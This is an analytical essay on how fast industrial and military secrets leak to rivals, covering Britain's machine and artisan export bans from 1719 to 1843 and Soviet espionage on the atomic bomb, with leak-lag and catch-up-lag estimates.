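# How quickly industrial and military technological secrets leak to rivals

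## What it means for a technological secret to leak

Technological secrecy is the practice of keeping the knowledge behind a product, process or weapon from rivals who could use it. Governments classify documents and limit who may work on a project. Firms rely on locked laboratories, contracts and trade secret law, which protects valuable business information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Both use secrecy to keep a lead over their rivals. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) pointed out in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that a firm has reason to pay for research only if it can keep enough of the return, even though its customers would gain from quick imitation. How long a lead lasts depends on how soon rivals learn the secret and how soon they can use it.

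The Soviet atomic bomb shows that a country can learn a weapon is feasible years before it can build one. In July 1941 a group of British physicists, the M.A.U.D. Committee (1941), reported to their government that a uranium bomb was feasible. That September John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked as private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary. Ord (2022) noted in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviets thus had the British findings about as early as American scientists did, even though Britain had sent the United States a copy. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until August 1949.

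The leak lag is the time between a discovery or decision and a rival obtaining the essential information about it. For the British report in 1941, it was two or three months. The catch-up lag is the time between the leader's first working version and the rival's equivalent. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, so the Soviet catch-up lag was about four years. In this case, secrecy looks hopeless if judged by the leak lag alone but fairly effective if judged by the catch-up lag alone.

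Obtaining a secret does not by itself start a project. Moscow at first did nothing with the summary, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In Washington, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered.

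### What there is to keep secret

A technological secret is usually several secrets of different sizes, and they get out at different speeds.

The smallest secret that can leak is that a technology is possible. Ord describes the feasibility of the atomic bomb as a single, very valuable bit of information. Before 1945 no government knew whether a bomb would take years or decades or how much it would cost, and a government that guessed wrong would lose everything it had spent. Proof of feasibility removes that risk. The leader can hardly hide that proof once it uses the technology, and the Soviet programme expanded immediately after Hiroshima. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded that nobody had ever managed to keep discoveries of this kind secret, citing the atomic bomb and hypersonic flight.

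A slightly more detailed leak reveals that a particular rival is working on the problem. Everyone on a project knows that it exists, and so do many people around it. Within days of Britain's 1941 decision to begin bomb research, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Secrecy can also reveal a project. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that there was a secret programme. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books.

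A leak can also reveal which approach works. The leader has to discover this, and rivals cannot infer it from the existence of a project, but it may fit in a sentence that one well-placed source can pass on. For example, Soviet physicists had considered only reactors made from uniform mixtures of uranium and a moderator (the material that slows neutrons down), and in 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943 their spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors with ordinary uranium. The Soviets then tried uneven arrangements and, without needing a drawing, almost at once found the right one, a lattice. German physicists, who got no such hint about graphite, mismeasured its quality as a moderator, dropped it, and depended on scarce heavy water for the rest of the war.

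A full design is much bulkier. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, noted that the latest batch of intelligence he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. Before a rival can get a design this way, the leader must finish it, and someone with access must copy it and get it out. The Defense Science Board thought secrecy was most useful at this stage. It wanted to leave research and early development mostly open, cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent, and concentrate protection on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques.

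The most detailed secret is the skill to build the technology. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. States that already had a rival's weapon plans have been delayed because they lacked it. Tacit knowledge matters for ordinary products too. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield reported the cost of legally copying 48 new products. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that patents do not disclose. Such know-how spreads slowly because a rival has to hire people who have it or gain it through practice.

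The number of people who know a secret accounts for part of these differences. *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for American classification officers that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, offers a rough model. The chance that a secret reaches an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. It also depends on how many messages each of them sends, how many copies circulate, how many outsiders receive them, and how likely such an outsider is to pass the information on. The risk from deliberate spying depends only on the number of people who know the secret, while the risk from careless talk grows with the square of that number, because it depends on how many pairs of colleagues could discuss it. Doubling a project's staff from 100 to 200 therefore doubles the risk from spying, but it raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900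 and so roughly quadruples the risk from careless talk.

### How secrets get out

Publication is the most open channel, and it includes patents and official reports as well as journal articles. A rival can also buy or capture the product and take it apart (reverse engineering). Suppliers and customers see specifications and prototypes early, and they may also deal with competitors. Employees who move to a rival take their knowledge with them. Spies copy documents or recruit insiders to do it. Independent rediscovery, in which a rival finds the same thing through its own work, is not a leak, but it still ends the leader's exclusive hold.

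Information can spread slowly even through open channels. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace the spread of ideas through the American economy and found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Rivals may also overlook a publication. In 1940 American physicists published their creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The article would have helped the Soviets, but they noticed it only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium. Information tends to spread faster through personal contact. In *Appropriability, R&D Spending, and Technological Performance*, Levin used a survey of 650 research executives in 130 industries and found that imitation takes less time where channels based on personal communication work well, and also where reverse engineering does.

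Estimates of how long secrets last often combine the different ways a rival can learn them. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. This was only a guess, though by experienced people, including Edward Teller. It covered both theft and rediscovery, and tighter security would not stop a rival from rediscovering a technique, so the estimate is little help in judging how much longer it would keep a secret.

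### Two routes to a working copy

A simple relation keeps these things apart. A rival can reach a working version by its own research, or it can wait for the leaked information and build from that. It succeeds at whichever date comes first:

rival's success = the earlier of (a) the date its own work would succeed and (b) the date of the leak plus the time to build

The espionage gain is how much sooner the rival succeeds than it would have without the stolen information, so it equals date (a) minus the actual date of success. If (a) comes first, the gain is zero.

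In an invented example, a firm discovers a new way to make batteries in month 0 and has a working product in month 12. Without spying, its rival would have one in month 60. But a spy gives the rival the process in month 10, and after another 30 months spent building a plant and getting it to run, the rival succeeds in month 40. The leak lag is 10 months, the catch-up lag is 28 months (from month 12 to month 40) and the espionage gain is 20 months (month 40 instead of month 60). The table shows what happens when one part of this example changes at a time.

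| Invented case | Leak lag (months) | Time to build after the leak | Rival succeeds in month | Catch-up lag | Espionage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| Better security | 20 | 30 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| No leak at all | none | none | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| Easy to build | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Hard to build | 10 | 55 | 60 | 48 | 0 |

Perfect secrecy keeps the leader ahead for at most 48 months in this case, because the rival can then catch up through its own research. A leak after 10 months eliminates nearly all of that lead if the product is easy to build, but doesn't help the rival if the product is hard to build.

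Real cases don't fit the formula neatly. The time to build includes the time spent deciding whether to believe the information. The Soviets had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and his colleagues checked everything themselves because they could not be sure it was reliable. The two routes also overlap. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) described how Kurchatov, who could not reveal his sources, suggested stolen ideas to his colleagues as promising lines of research, which they then investigated on their own. Much of the spies' information therefore helped him choose what his colleagues should try.

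Stolen information can also be wrong. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out not to work. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, this intelligence first got Soviet scientists interested in such a weapon, but they also worked until early 1954 on a version of the failed design. The formula does not allow for a negative gain, but a rival that cannot tell good secrets from bad ones may end up with one.

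The harder problem is that nobody observes date (a). Once a rival has stolen the information, we can only estimate when it would have succeeded unaided, and estimates differ. Ord reports common estimates that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. On those estimates, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The historian John Earl Haynes thinks spying helped more. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, he says that the Soviets avoided dead ends and needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower. His claim about time is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the Soviet crash programme took about as long as the American one. But the Soviet Union was in ruins and short of uranium, and without stolen plans it might have taken a good deal longer.

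### What the record leaves out

Measurements of how fast secrets leak can only include the leaks that someone noticed. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, had elaborate protection. According to an official history described by FAS, one counter-intelligence agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. Soviet agents still got in, and historians are still finding them. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reported on Seborer, who defected in 1951 and died in Moscow in 2015. The FBI eventually learned what he had done but kept it secret. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes Clarence Hiskey, a chemist whom the FBI and Army Intelligence identified years before the famous atomic spy cases became public, but who was then largely forgotten.

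Even the people who benefit from a theft may not know about it. Many Soviet bomb scientists believed that another Soviet group had worked on the same problems, and they credited Kurchatov with remarkable scientific intuition. They learned otherwise only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. If the archives had stayed closed, historians might well have mistaken some of those thefts for independent rediscovery.

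Secrets that held are just as easy to miss. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, rejected the claim that no secret lasts long. He pointed to the years of work on detecting submarines with sound pulses, which the United States kept secret until it needed the results. Holloway suggests that the 1949 Soviet test might have stayed secret too if the United States had not finished a long-range detection system in time. A collection of known leaks contains no cases like these, so it makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Undetected thefts cause the opposite error, because they make projects that leaked look secure. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

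Famous cases can also mislead. All five major powers worked on an atomic bomb during the war, but only the Soviets spied on the others with great success, and they had the unusual advantages of existing spy networks and many recruits who believed in communism. Ord grants that this is the main objection to drawing general lessons from the episode, though he still expects spying to work well for those who try it.

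Surveys of ordinary firms avoid some of this. Mansfield picked his 48 products more or less at random from the recent launches of major firms in the American Northeast. In a separate survey of 100 firms, he found that the details of a new product or process generally reach rivals within about a year. But executives can report only the leaks they know about. Also, 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so for those he used the innovator's estimate of how long a copy would take.

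## Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers, 1719 to 1843

As Britain became the leading industrial country in the eighteenth century, it passed laws to keep its methods from spreading abroad. Parliament had already banned the export of knitting frames in 1696. In 1719 it began to punish people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and by 1786 it had banned the export of most textile and metalworking machinery. Workers could leave freely from 1824, and machines could be exported freely from 1843. Because the same laws applied to many machines and several rival countries, it is possible to compare how long different machines took to reach different rivals.

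### The laws

Under the 1719 act, anyone who enticed an artisan abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. The artisan faced harsher penalties if he was still abroad six months after a British diplomat warned him to come home. He forfeited his property in Britain, could no longer inherit there and lost his status as a subject. Workers were still leaving in 1814, so the government published a summary of the penalties, which is reproduced in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014).

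In 1750 Parliament raised the recruiter's fine to £500 per worker and the prison term to a year, and doubled both for a second offence. It also set a £200 fine for exporting the tools of the wool and silk trades. Acts passed between 1774 and 1786 extended the ban to machines for making cotton, iron and steel goods, and to models and plans of those machines. Dates vary slightly between histories. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) puts the first two acts in 1718 and 1749, when the parliamentary sessions began.

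Port officials had trouble telling artisans from other passengers. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, reached Boston with his tools and described his arrival in an 1817 letter to his mother, quoted in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977). American customs officers asked him whether he had taken a false oath to get away. He answered with a line of verse that blames a false oath on whoever demands it, and they laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

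### Lombe, Slater and Lowell

While Britain was passing the first of these acts, Englishmen were copying Italian silk machinery. Workshops in Piedmont had machines that twisted raw silk into strong yarn, and it was illegal to reveal how they worked. According to the BBC's *Killed for spying*, a young Englishman named John Lombe slipped into one workshop at night, sketched the machines and took the sketches to Derby in 1717, and some Italian craftsmen came too. By 1721 Lombe and his half-brother had a five-storey mill with three dozen large machines and a waterwheel. Italians had built powered silk machines since the thirteenth century, and pictures of them go back to about 1500. Even counting from 1500, the leak lag was more than two centuries, but Lombe took only four years to copy the machines once he had the design and the craftsmen.

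The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun many threads at once, crossed the Atlantic much faster. James Hargreaves patented it in June 1770. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and, as Jeremy established, built the first known jenny in Philadelphia within about a year. In April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine printed a picture of another jenny, by Christopher Tully, that already improved on Hargreaves's design. Hague needed no permission to emigrate, since Pennsylvania was still a British colony, and any competent carpenter could build a jenny.

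Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, was harder to copy. It spun cotton continuously, using rollers to draw out the fibres, and could run on water power. American states paid for such machines. In October 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to the machine builder John Hague. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, read about the reward in a newspaper and decided to emigrate. He reached New York in 1789 and went on to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had frames that nobody could get to work properly. Slater's own frames are usually said to have been spinning at Pawtucket by December 1790. The leak lag was about 20 years and the catch-up lag about 21, but Slater needed little more than a year after he arrived to get his frames working.

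Germany copied Arkwright's spinning frame before the United States did. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, a German merchant, heard of the invention in the early 1770s and opened a cotton mill near Düsseldorf in 1783. Although he needed about a decade to go from knowing that the machine existed to opening a mill, he was still seven years ahead of the Americans.

Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom while visiting Britain in 1810 and 1811, and his company had one working at Waltham, Massachusetts, in 1814. Counted from Edmund Cartwright's 1785 patent for a power loom, the leak lag was about 25 years and the catch-up lag was 29. But Cartwright's looms worked badly. In 1796 Robert Miller, a Scot, patented a device that stopped the loom when the shuttle jammed. Counted from Miller's patent, the lags were about 14 and 18 years.

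Lowell's spying may not have mattered much to when the United States got power looms. When a spinning firm in Delaware looked for power looms in the spring of 1814, it found three people in Philadelphia who owned them. One of these looms, Thomas Siddall's, had Miller's device, and Siddall worked closely with immigrant families from Lancashire. The United States would therefore have had power looms by 1814 even without Lowell's spying.

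| Technology and route | Leader's version | Rival gets the know-how | Rival's working version | Leak lag (years) | Catch-up lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered silk machines, Italy to Britain | by about 1500 | 1717 | 1721 | over 200 | over 200 |
| Spinning jenny, Britain to America | 1770 | 1774 | 1775 | 4 | 5 |
| Water frame, Britain to America | 1769 | 1789 | 1790 | 20 | 21 |
| Power loom, Britain to America, from Cartwright | 1785 | 1810–11 | 1814 | 25–26 | 29 |
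| Power loom, Britain to America, from Miller | 1796 | 1810–11 | 1814 | 14–15 | 18 |

In the textile cases, most of the delay came before the right person arrived, and a working machine followed within one to four years. The Soviet atomic bomb showed the reverse pattern, with a quick leak followed by slow construction. However, the table dates each textile leak from the person's arrival, and rivals often had part of the information earlier.

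### Machines without mechanics

Getting a machine out of Britain did not guarantee that anyone abroad could use it. In 1783, only four years after Samuel Crompton invented the spinning mule, someone shipped one to Philadelphia. The mule combined features of the jenny and the water frame and could spin much finer thread. Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first jenny, tried to assemble the mule and failed, even though he had the complete hardware rather than just a spy's drawings.

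Copies made without enough know-how could also be poor. William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for an American patent in June 1790 on a spinning frame based on Arkwright's. His drawing includes a British improvement of 1772 that wound the thread much faster, so he had more to work from than the original patent. But the drawing appears to show only two pairs of rollers where Arkwright had four, which would have seriously limited how far the machine could draw out the cotton.

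The French government also learned that written instructions were not enough to transfer a craft. For several decades it employed John Holker, a Jacobite exile from near Manchester, to collect British tools and samples and to entice workers to France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Holker reported to Daniel-Charles Trudaine, who directed French commercial policy, and later to Trudaine's son, Trudaine de Montigny. In 1762 the younger Trudaine wrote that crafts would never pass from one nation to another in writing, because people could learn them only by seeing and practising them. The historian J. R. Harris, who spent much of his career studying these transfers, also judged written descriptions, plans and drawings "only marginally useful", in a passage quoted in Epstein's *Transferring Technical Knowledge And Innovating In Europe, C.1200-C.1800*.

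Epstein's explanation is that manuals left out the tricks that made a process work, and their writers had seldom practised the craft. Skilled workers also could not easily describe the cues they responded to. He even claims that no innovation of the period spread through print alone.

French agents recruited workers by visiting English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offering high wages. In France, employers used contracts and debts to keep them, and the police helped by controlling their passports. Some employers sent workers back to England to fetch the newest machines and recruit more colleagues.

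In the 1820s, British engineers and manufacturers still disagreed about whether foreigners could copy a machine from a drawing. Henry Maudslay, a leading London engineer, told a parliamentary committee that the French needed only the plates in an encyclopaedia. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model was not enough and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy thinks both sides were generalising from their own workshops. Maudslay had developed precision tools for cutting metal and overestimated rivals who did not yet have them, while the Manchester men worked in a trade where much was still done by hand.

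According to Jeremy, when a technology is new to a country, someone who already understands it has to come with the hardware. Once local mechanics have mastered it, they can learn later improvements from drawings, models or sample machines. He sees signs of this second stage by the 1820s. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that compares the British bans with American controls on chip exports to China, cites Jeremy's later article to add that know-how was also moving from individual artisans to small specialised teams and then into machine tools.

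### The ban on machines after 1824

Parliament gave up restricting skilled workers before it gave up restricting machines. A select committee reported in May 1824 that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the laws, and that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop them by any law. The laws also discouraged artisans from returning. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, gives the finding that many British artisans abroad wanted to come home but did not dare, because they wrongly believed that they would be punished for having left.

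The ban on machines lasted another 19 years, but its exceptions made little sense. The Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, could license exports, and it tended to allow heavy machines that contained a lot of metal and refuse light, ingenious ones. It also allowed "tools", which by then included large planing machines and lathes. Foreign workshops needed these to build the machines that Britain was withholding, as the MP Emerson Tennent complained in 1841.

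Smugglers exported much of the machinery that could not leave Britain legally. In Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, the Manchester MP Mark Philips cites a pamphlet by British machine makers that put the average cost of smuggling at 25 percent of the price for a whole cotton mill's machinery, and at 40 to 50 percent for bulky machines. One exporter boasted of having shipped 500 spiral blades for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, a farm tool. In Berlin, Tennent had seen rooms full of British textile machines and models, and his hosts assured him they received each improvement as soon as it appeared in Britain.

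By then the ban worked roughly like a tax on foreign buyers. In 1843 William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, estimated how heavy it was, in a speech printed in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. Foreigners paid 20 to 30 percent more than British manufacturers for equally good machines. If they could import freely from Britain, they would still pay about 10 percent for carriage and 10 to 15 percent in import duty, so Gladstone put their saving at 5 to 10 percent of the machine's price. Machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the cloth or yarn, by the ban's own supporters' reckoning. The ban therefore raised a foreign rival's costs by:

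5% × (5% to 10%) = 0.25% to 0.5%

Gladstone and the machine makers who supplied the smuggling rates were arguing for repeal, so they had reason to make the ban look useless. Tennent, who was undecided, gave figures that suggest a larger handicap for foreign manufacturers. He said that a new linen mill in Ghent had cost about £8 per spindle, compared with £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. He also said that some continental buyers paid 50 to 75 percent above the British price for smuggled machines, which they probably would not have done if local machines had been as good.

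### Whether the bans bought time

The bans deserve credit only for the delay that would not have happened without them. Rivals eventually got all of these machines, but the bans may still have slowed them down. Part of the 21-year gap between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill might have occurred without the bans.

The laws probably had some effect early on. In the years after the 1719 act, British diplomats in France persuaded artisans to come home, though French recruiting soon resumed. The mule of 1783 suggests that stopping people was more useful than stopping machines, because the machine reached Philadelphia but no one there understood it. The jenny's quick spread fits this, since the man who carried it was free to leave, but the jenny was so simple that it would probably have spread quickly anyway.

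Much of the delay had causes other than the bans. The War of Independence disrupted trade with America from 1775 to 1783. Arkwright didn't let outsiders see his works, and many British mills had high walls and a gatehouse. Workers also had a reason to keep quiet, because teaching foreigners would eventually lower their wages. Germany and the United States faced the same British laws, but Brügelmann's mill in Germany opened seven years before Slater's frames ran in the United States.

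Cost and demand slowed adoption even after the know-how had arrived. In the 1820 census of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy could identify the machine type for 5,728 of about 28,000 spindles. Nearly half of those were on jennies and only 14 percent on mules, four decades after Crompton invented the mule. Jeremy notes that wool manufacturers would have preferred mules if they could have afforded them and found people to run them.

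These dates suggest to me that the bans delayed the spread of complicated machines by a few years at most, and had very little effect by the 1830s. Jeremy also finds that the policy was contradictory and impossible to enforce by then.

The bans also helped foreign machine builders by shielding them from British competition. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, though 1838 was an unusually speculative year. When Britain relaxed its controls on cotton machinery in the early 1840s, workshops in Zurich stopped making such machinery because they could not compete with Lancashire, and Belgian makers complained that they were losing their trade too.

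## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1941 to 1955

By October 1945 Soviet agents had sent Moscow nearly every major secret of the American and British atomic bomb project, including a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until August 1949. Its physicists then built a hydrogen bomb without a usable stolen design, only about three years after the Americans. Comparing the two bombs gives some idea of how much the spies contributed.

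### When each secret reached Moscow

Ord listed the main leaks, relying mostly on the historian Richard Rhodes, and concluded that key ideas reached Moscow roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The table compares his dates with those in other accounts, including Holloway's.

| Secret | Allies had it | Moscow had it | Through whom | Leak lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible (M.A.U.D. report) | July 1941 | September or October 1941 | Cairncross | 2–3 months |
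| Reactors can run on ordinary uranium | July 1939 (idea); December 1942 (working reactor) | March 1943 | Uncertain | 44 months from the idea; 3 from the reactor |
| Reactors make plutonium, which works in a bomb | May 1940 (theory); early 1941 (element isolated) | March 1943 | Uncertain | 34 months from the theory; about 24 from the element |
| Plutonium bombs can use implosion | 1943, after Los Alamos opened | December 1944 to March 1945 | Hall, then Fuchs | About 2 years at most |
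| Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | 16 July 1945 (first test) | June to October 1945 | Fuchs, with parts from Greenglass | From 1 month before the test to 3 months after |

Cairncross delivered the M.A.U.D. summary in September 1941 according to Ord, or in October according to Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview. The difference hardly matters, because the Soviet state then held the report for about a year before showing it to a scientist who could use it. Kurchatov saw it in the autumn of 1942 and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

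Soviet intelligence was also following the American work by then. In April 1942, Moscow cabled its New York station that a report from the chemist Clarence Hiskey on American uranium research was accurate but exaggerated what the Americans had achieved (Wilson Center, *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*). Moscow presumably had other sources to compare the report with.

The leak lag for plutonium depends on whether we count from the theory or from the isolation of the element. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that a reactor should produce plutonium, element 94, and that it should work in a bomb. They isolated it in early 1941. Moscow heard about it in March 1943, nearly three years after the theory but only about two years after the isolation. The lag for reactors that run on ordinary uranium also depends on the starting date, because Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi conceived them in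 1939 but did not have one working until December 1942. Ord's upper limit of two years therefore holds for results the Allies had confirmed, but some of their ideas stayed secret for longer.

Nobody is sure who passed on the plutonium secret. Ord tentatively suggests Fuchs. According to the History News Network's *The spy who started the Cold War*, KGB files describe the Austrian scientist Engelbert Broda as the "main source" of atomic intelligence in Britain. *The Viennese Connection*, a study of Austrian communists in Britain, also identifies him as a nuclear spy. In the spring of 1943, an unidentified physicist whom Ord calls "Perseus" supplied summaries of 237 secret American papers, some on plutonium.

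More spies may still be identified. Anatoli Yatskov, a Soviet intelligence officer, said that the FBI had uncovered perhaps less than half of his network, the Federation of American Scientists reported in 1994. In 2019, the historians who identified Oscar Seborer were still waiting for files on what he did at Los Alamos, according to The Moscow Times. The dates in the table are therefore the latest plausible ones, since an undiscovered source could have delivered the same secret earlier.

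An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. In his list of leaks, Ord writes that Moscow learned of implosion in March 1945, but in his list of spies he writes that Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, described an implosion bomb in October 1944. According to Smithsonian magazine, Hall first contacted the Soviets that October and delivered a report on the plutonium bomb in December, which could reconcile the two dates.

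The bomb's detailed design leaked before the Americans tested it. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited Fuchs to the British project, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Fuchs handed over a description in June 1945. Ord dates the same leak to October, probably because that was when Beria received a detailed plan for Soviet scientists to copy, as *The Soviet Program Takes Root* describes. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges. Soviet agents even reported the first test in advance, though they gave the date as 10 July instead of 16 July and the expected yield as 5 kilotons, about a quarter of the real figure.

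### Why the bomb took another four years

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Until the war ended, it was too hard pressed to make much use of what its spies sent. Its project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, while the Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people by 1944. According to a progress report from February 1943, published by the Wilson Center, the Soviet project would miss its deadline for separating enough uranium-235 for laboratory research. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, complained to Beria that the state of Soviet work was still "completely unsatisfactory".

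Uranium was the first obstacle. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of it, and in 1943 the Soviets had a couple of tonnes. In August 1945 they still did not know where they would get the rest. They had not prospected seriously at home, and the Americans had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy. But Khariton and a colleague found another 100 tons hidden in a German town called Neustadt. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this find saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. If so, it saved about as much time as the lower estimates for all the information from spies.

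The Soviets found large uranium deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany in 1946, and eventually had about 200,000 people mining there and elsewhere in Eastern Europe. Their first experimental reactor started up that December, four years after the first American one, so almost all of the 49-month lag between the two countries' first bombs existed by then. The Americans took 31 months to get from first reactor to first bomb, and the Soviets took 32.

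The Soviets had the American bomb design throughout those 32 months, but they could not use it without plutonium. The reactor to make it did not start until June 1948, and they had trouble running it. They also had trouble enriching uranium, and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Americans were shocked at how early the Soviet test came, but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, two years before the test.

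Ord divides work on the bomb into insight, the sudden progress that very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that takes money and labour. All the scientific work on the Manhattan Project made up only 8 percent of its cost, while the uranium plants at Oak Ridge took 60 percent and the plutonium plant at Hanford took 20 percent. Spies could give the Soviets the results of the scientific work, but the Soviets had to build the plants themselves. By 1951 more than 600,000 people, including miners, were working on the Soviet bomb project.

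The insight was worth more than the 8 percent figure suggests. As Ord points out, scientists were cheap to hire, but there were very few good ones, and no government could have trained many more before the end of the war. With the insight, a government also knows which plants to build.

### How much time the spies saved

The common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years dates from soon after Fuchs's arrest. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), the Wanganui Chronicle's report of his interview, gives little basis for the number. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it".

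Five months later the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, put the gain at 18 months or more. It argued that the American programme would have been that much further along if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow knew by the end of 1945. But this estimates how much the information would have helped the Americans, who had uranium and could start building at once, while the Soviets had to wait for ore whatever their spies told them.

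The committee's staff also thought the Soviets had avoided expensive mistakes. The Americans had built plants using three methods to separate uranium-235, and gaseous diffusion, the one Fuchs had worked on, turned out to be far better than the others. However, Holloway says the Soviets pursued every route anyway, and their first bomb used plutonium. Any savings on uranium plants therefore did little to bring forward the 1949 test.

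Rhodes's estimate of two years has a clearer basis. He thinks the Soviets gained most from learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans published the information. That gave them a head start of 29 months, but they could not use all of it because Kurchatov began designing a reactor in 1943 and then lacked the uranium to build it. If he had started in August 1945, he could have done some of the design work while he waited for ore.

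The Soviets might also have thought of plutonium by themselves. German physicists worked out the theory in July 1940, only two months after the Americans, and the British did so by early 1941. But the German invasion had stopped most Soviet nuclear research, and Soviet physicists had already overlooked the American article on neptunium.

Fuchs also warned the Soviets about a problem with plutonium before they had any to measure, which probably mattered a good deal. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that makes it react too early, so the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of metal at another, fizzles. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would have found this out only after their own reactors had made some plutonium, and they might then have had to develop implosion in a hurry. The Americans ran into the problem partway through their project, and were lucky to have considered implosion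 already.

Holloway is more cautious than the others about numbers. He believes the stolen secrets saved the Soviets "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and that their physicists were good enough to succeed without the secrets, though more slowly. Kurchatov wrote during the war that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

Taking the usual range of 12 to 24 months, the Soviet catch-up lag without spies would have been:

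49 + 12 = 61 months, or 49 + 24 = 73 months

Spying therefore shortened the lag by between a fifth (12/61) and a third (24/73). The committee's estimate of 18 months gives 27 percent. These figures assume that Stalin would have started his crash programme in August 1945 anyway, which seems likely because Hiroshima persuaded him to start it. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Dean and the congressional staff made theirs in the same few months, before anyone in the West knew in detail about the Soviet uranium shortage, and later writers have often repeated the range without deriving it again.

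### What got out without spies

The destruction of Hiroshima advanced the Soviet project more than any agent's report did. By May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov had read most of the important intelligence, and that month they asked Stalin for a fairly modest expansion, including about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Holloway thinks the bombing surprised Stalin, even though he knew about the American project and had a good memory for what his officials told him.

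The Americans also published a great deal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected his scientists to scatter after the war and talk. He commissioned a public report to set the limits of what they could discuss, so that he could prosecute anyone who went further. The Smyth Report came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium separation, reactors and the production of plutonium, but omitted implosion. Ord judges that it would have helped most countries enormously. It was mainly useful to the Soviets as a check on their spies' reports.

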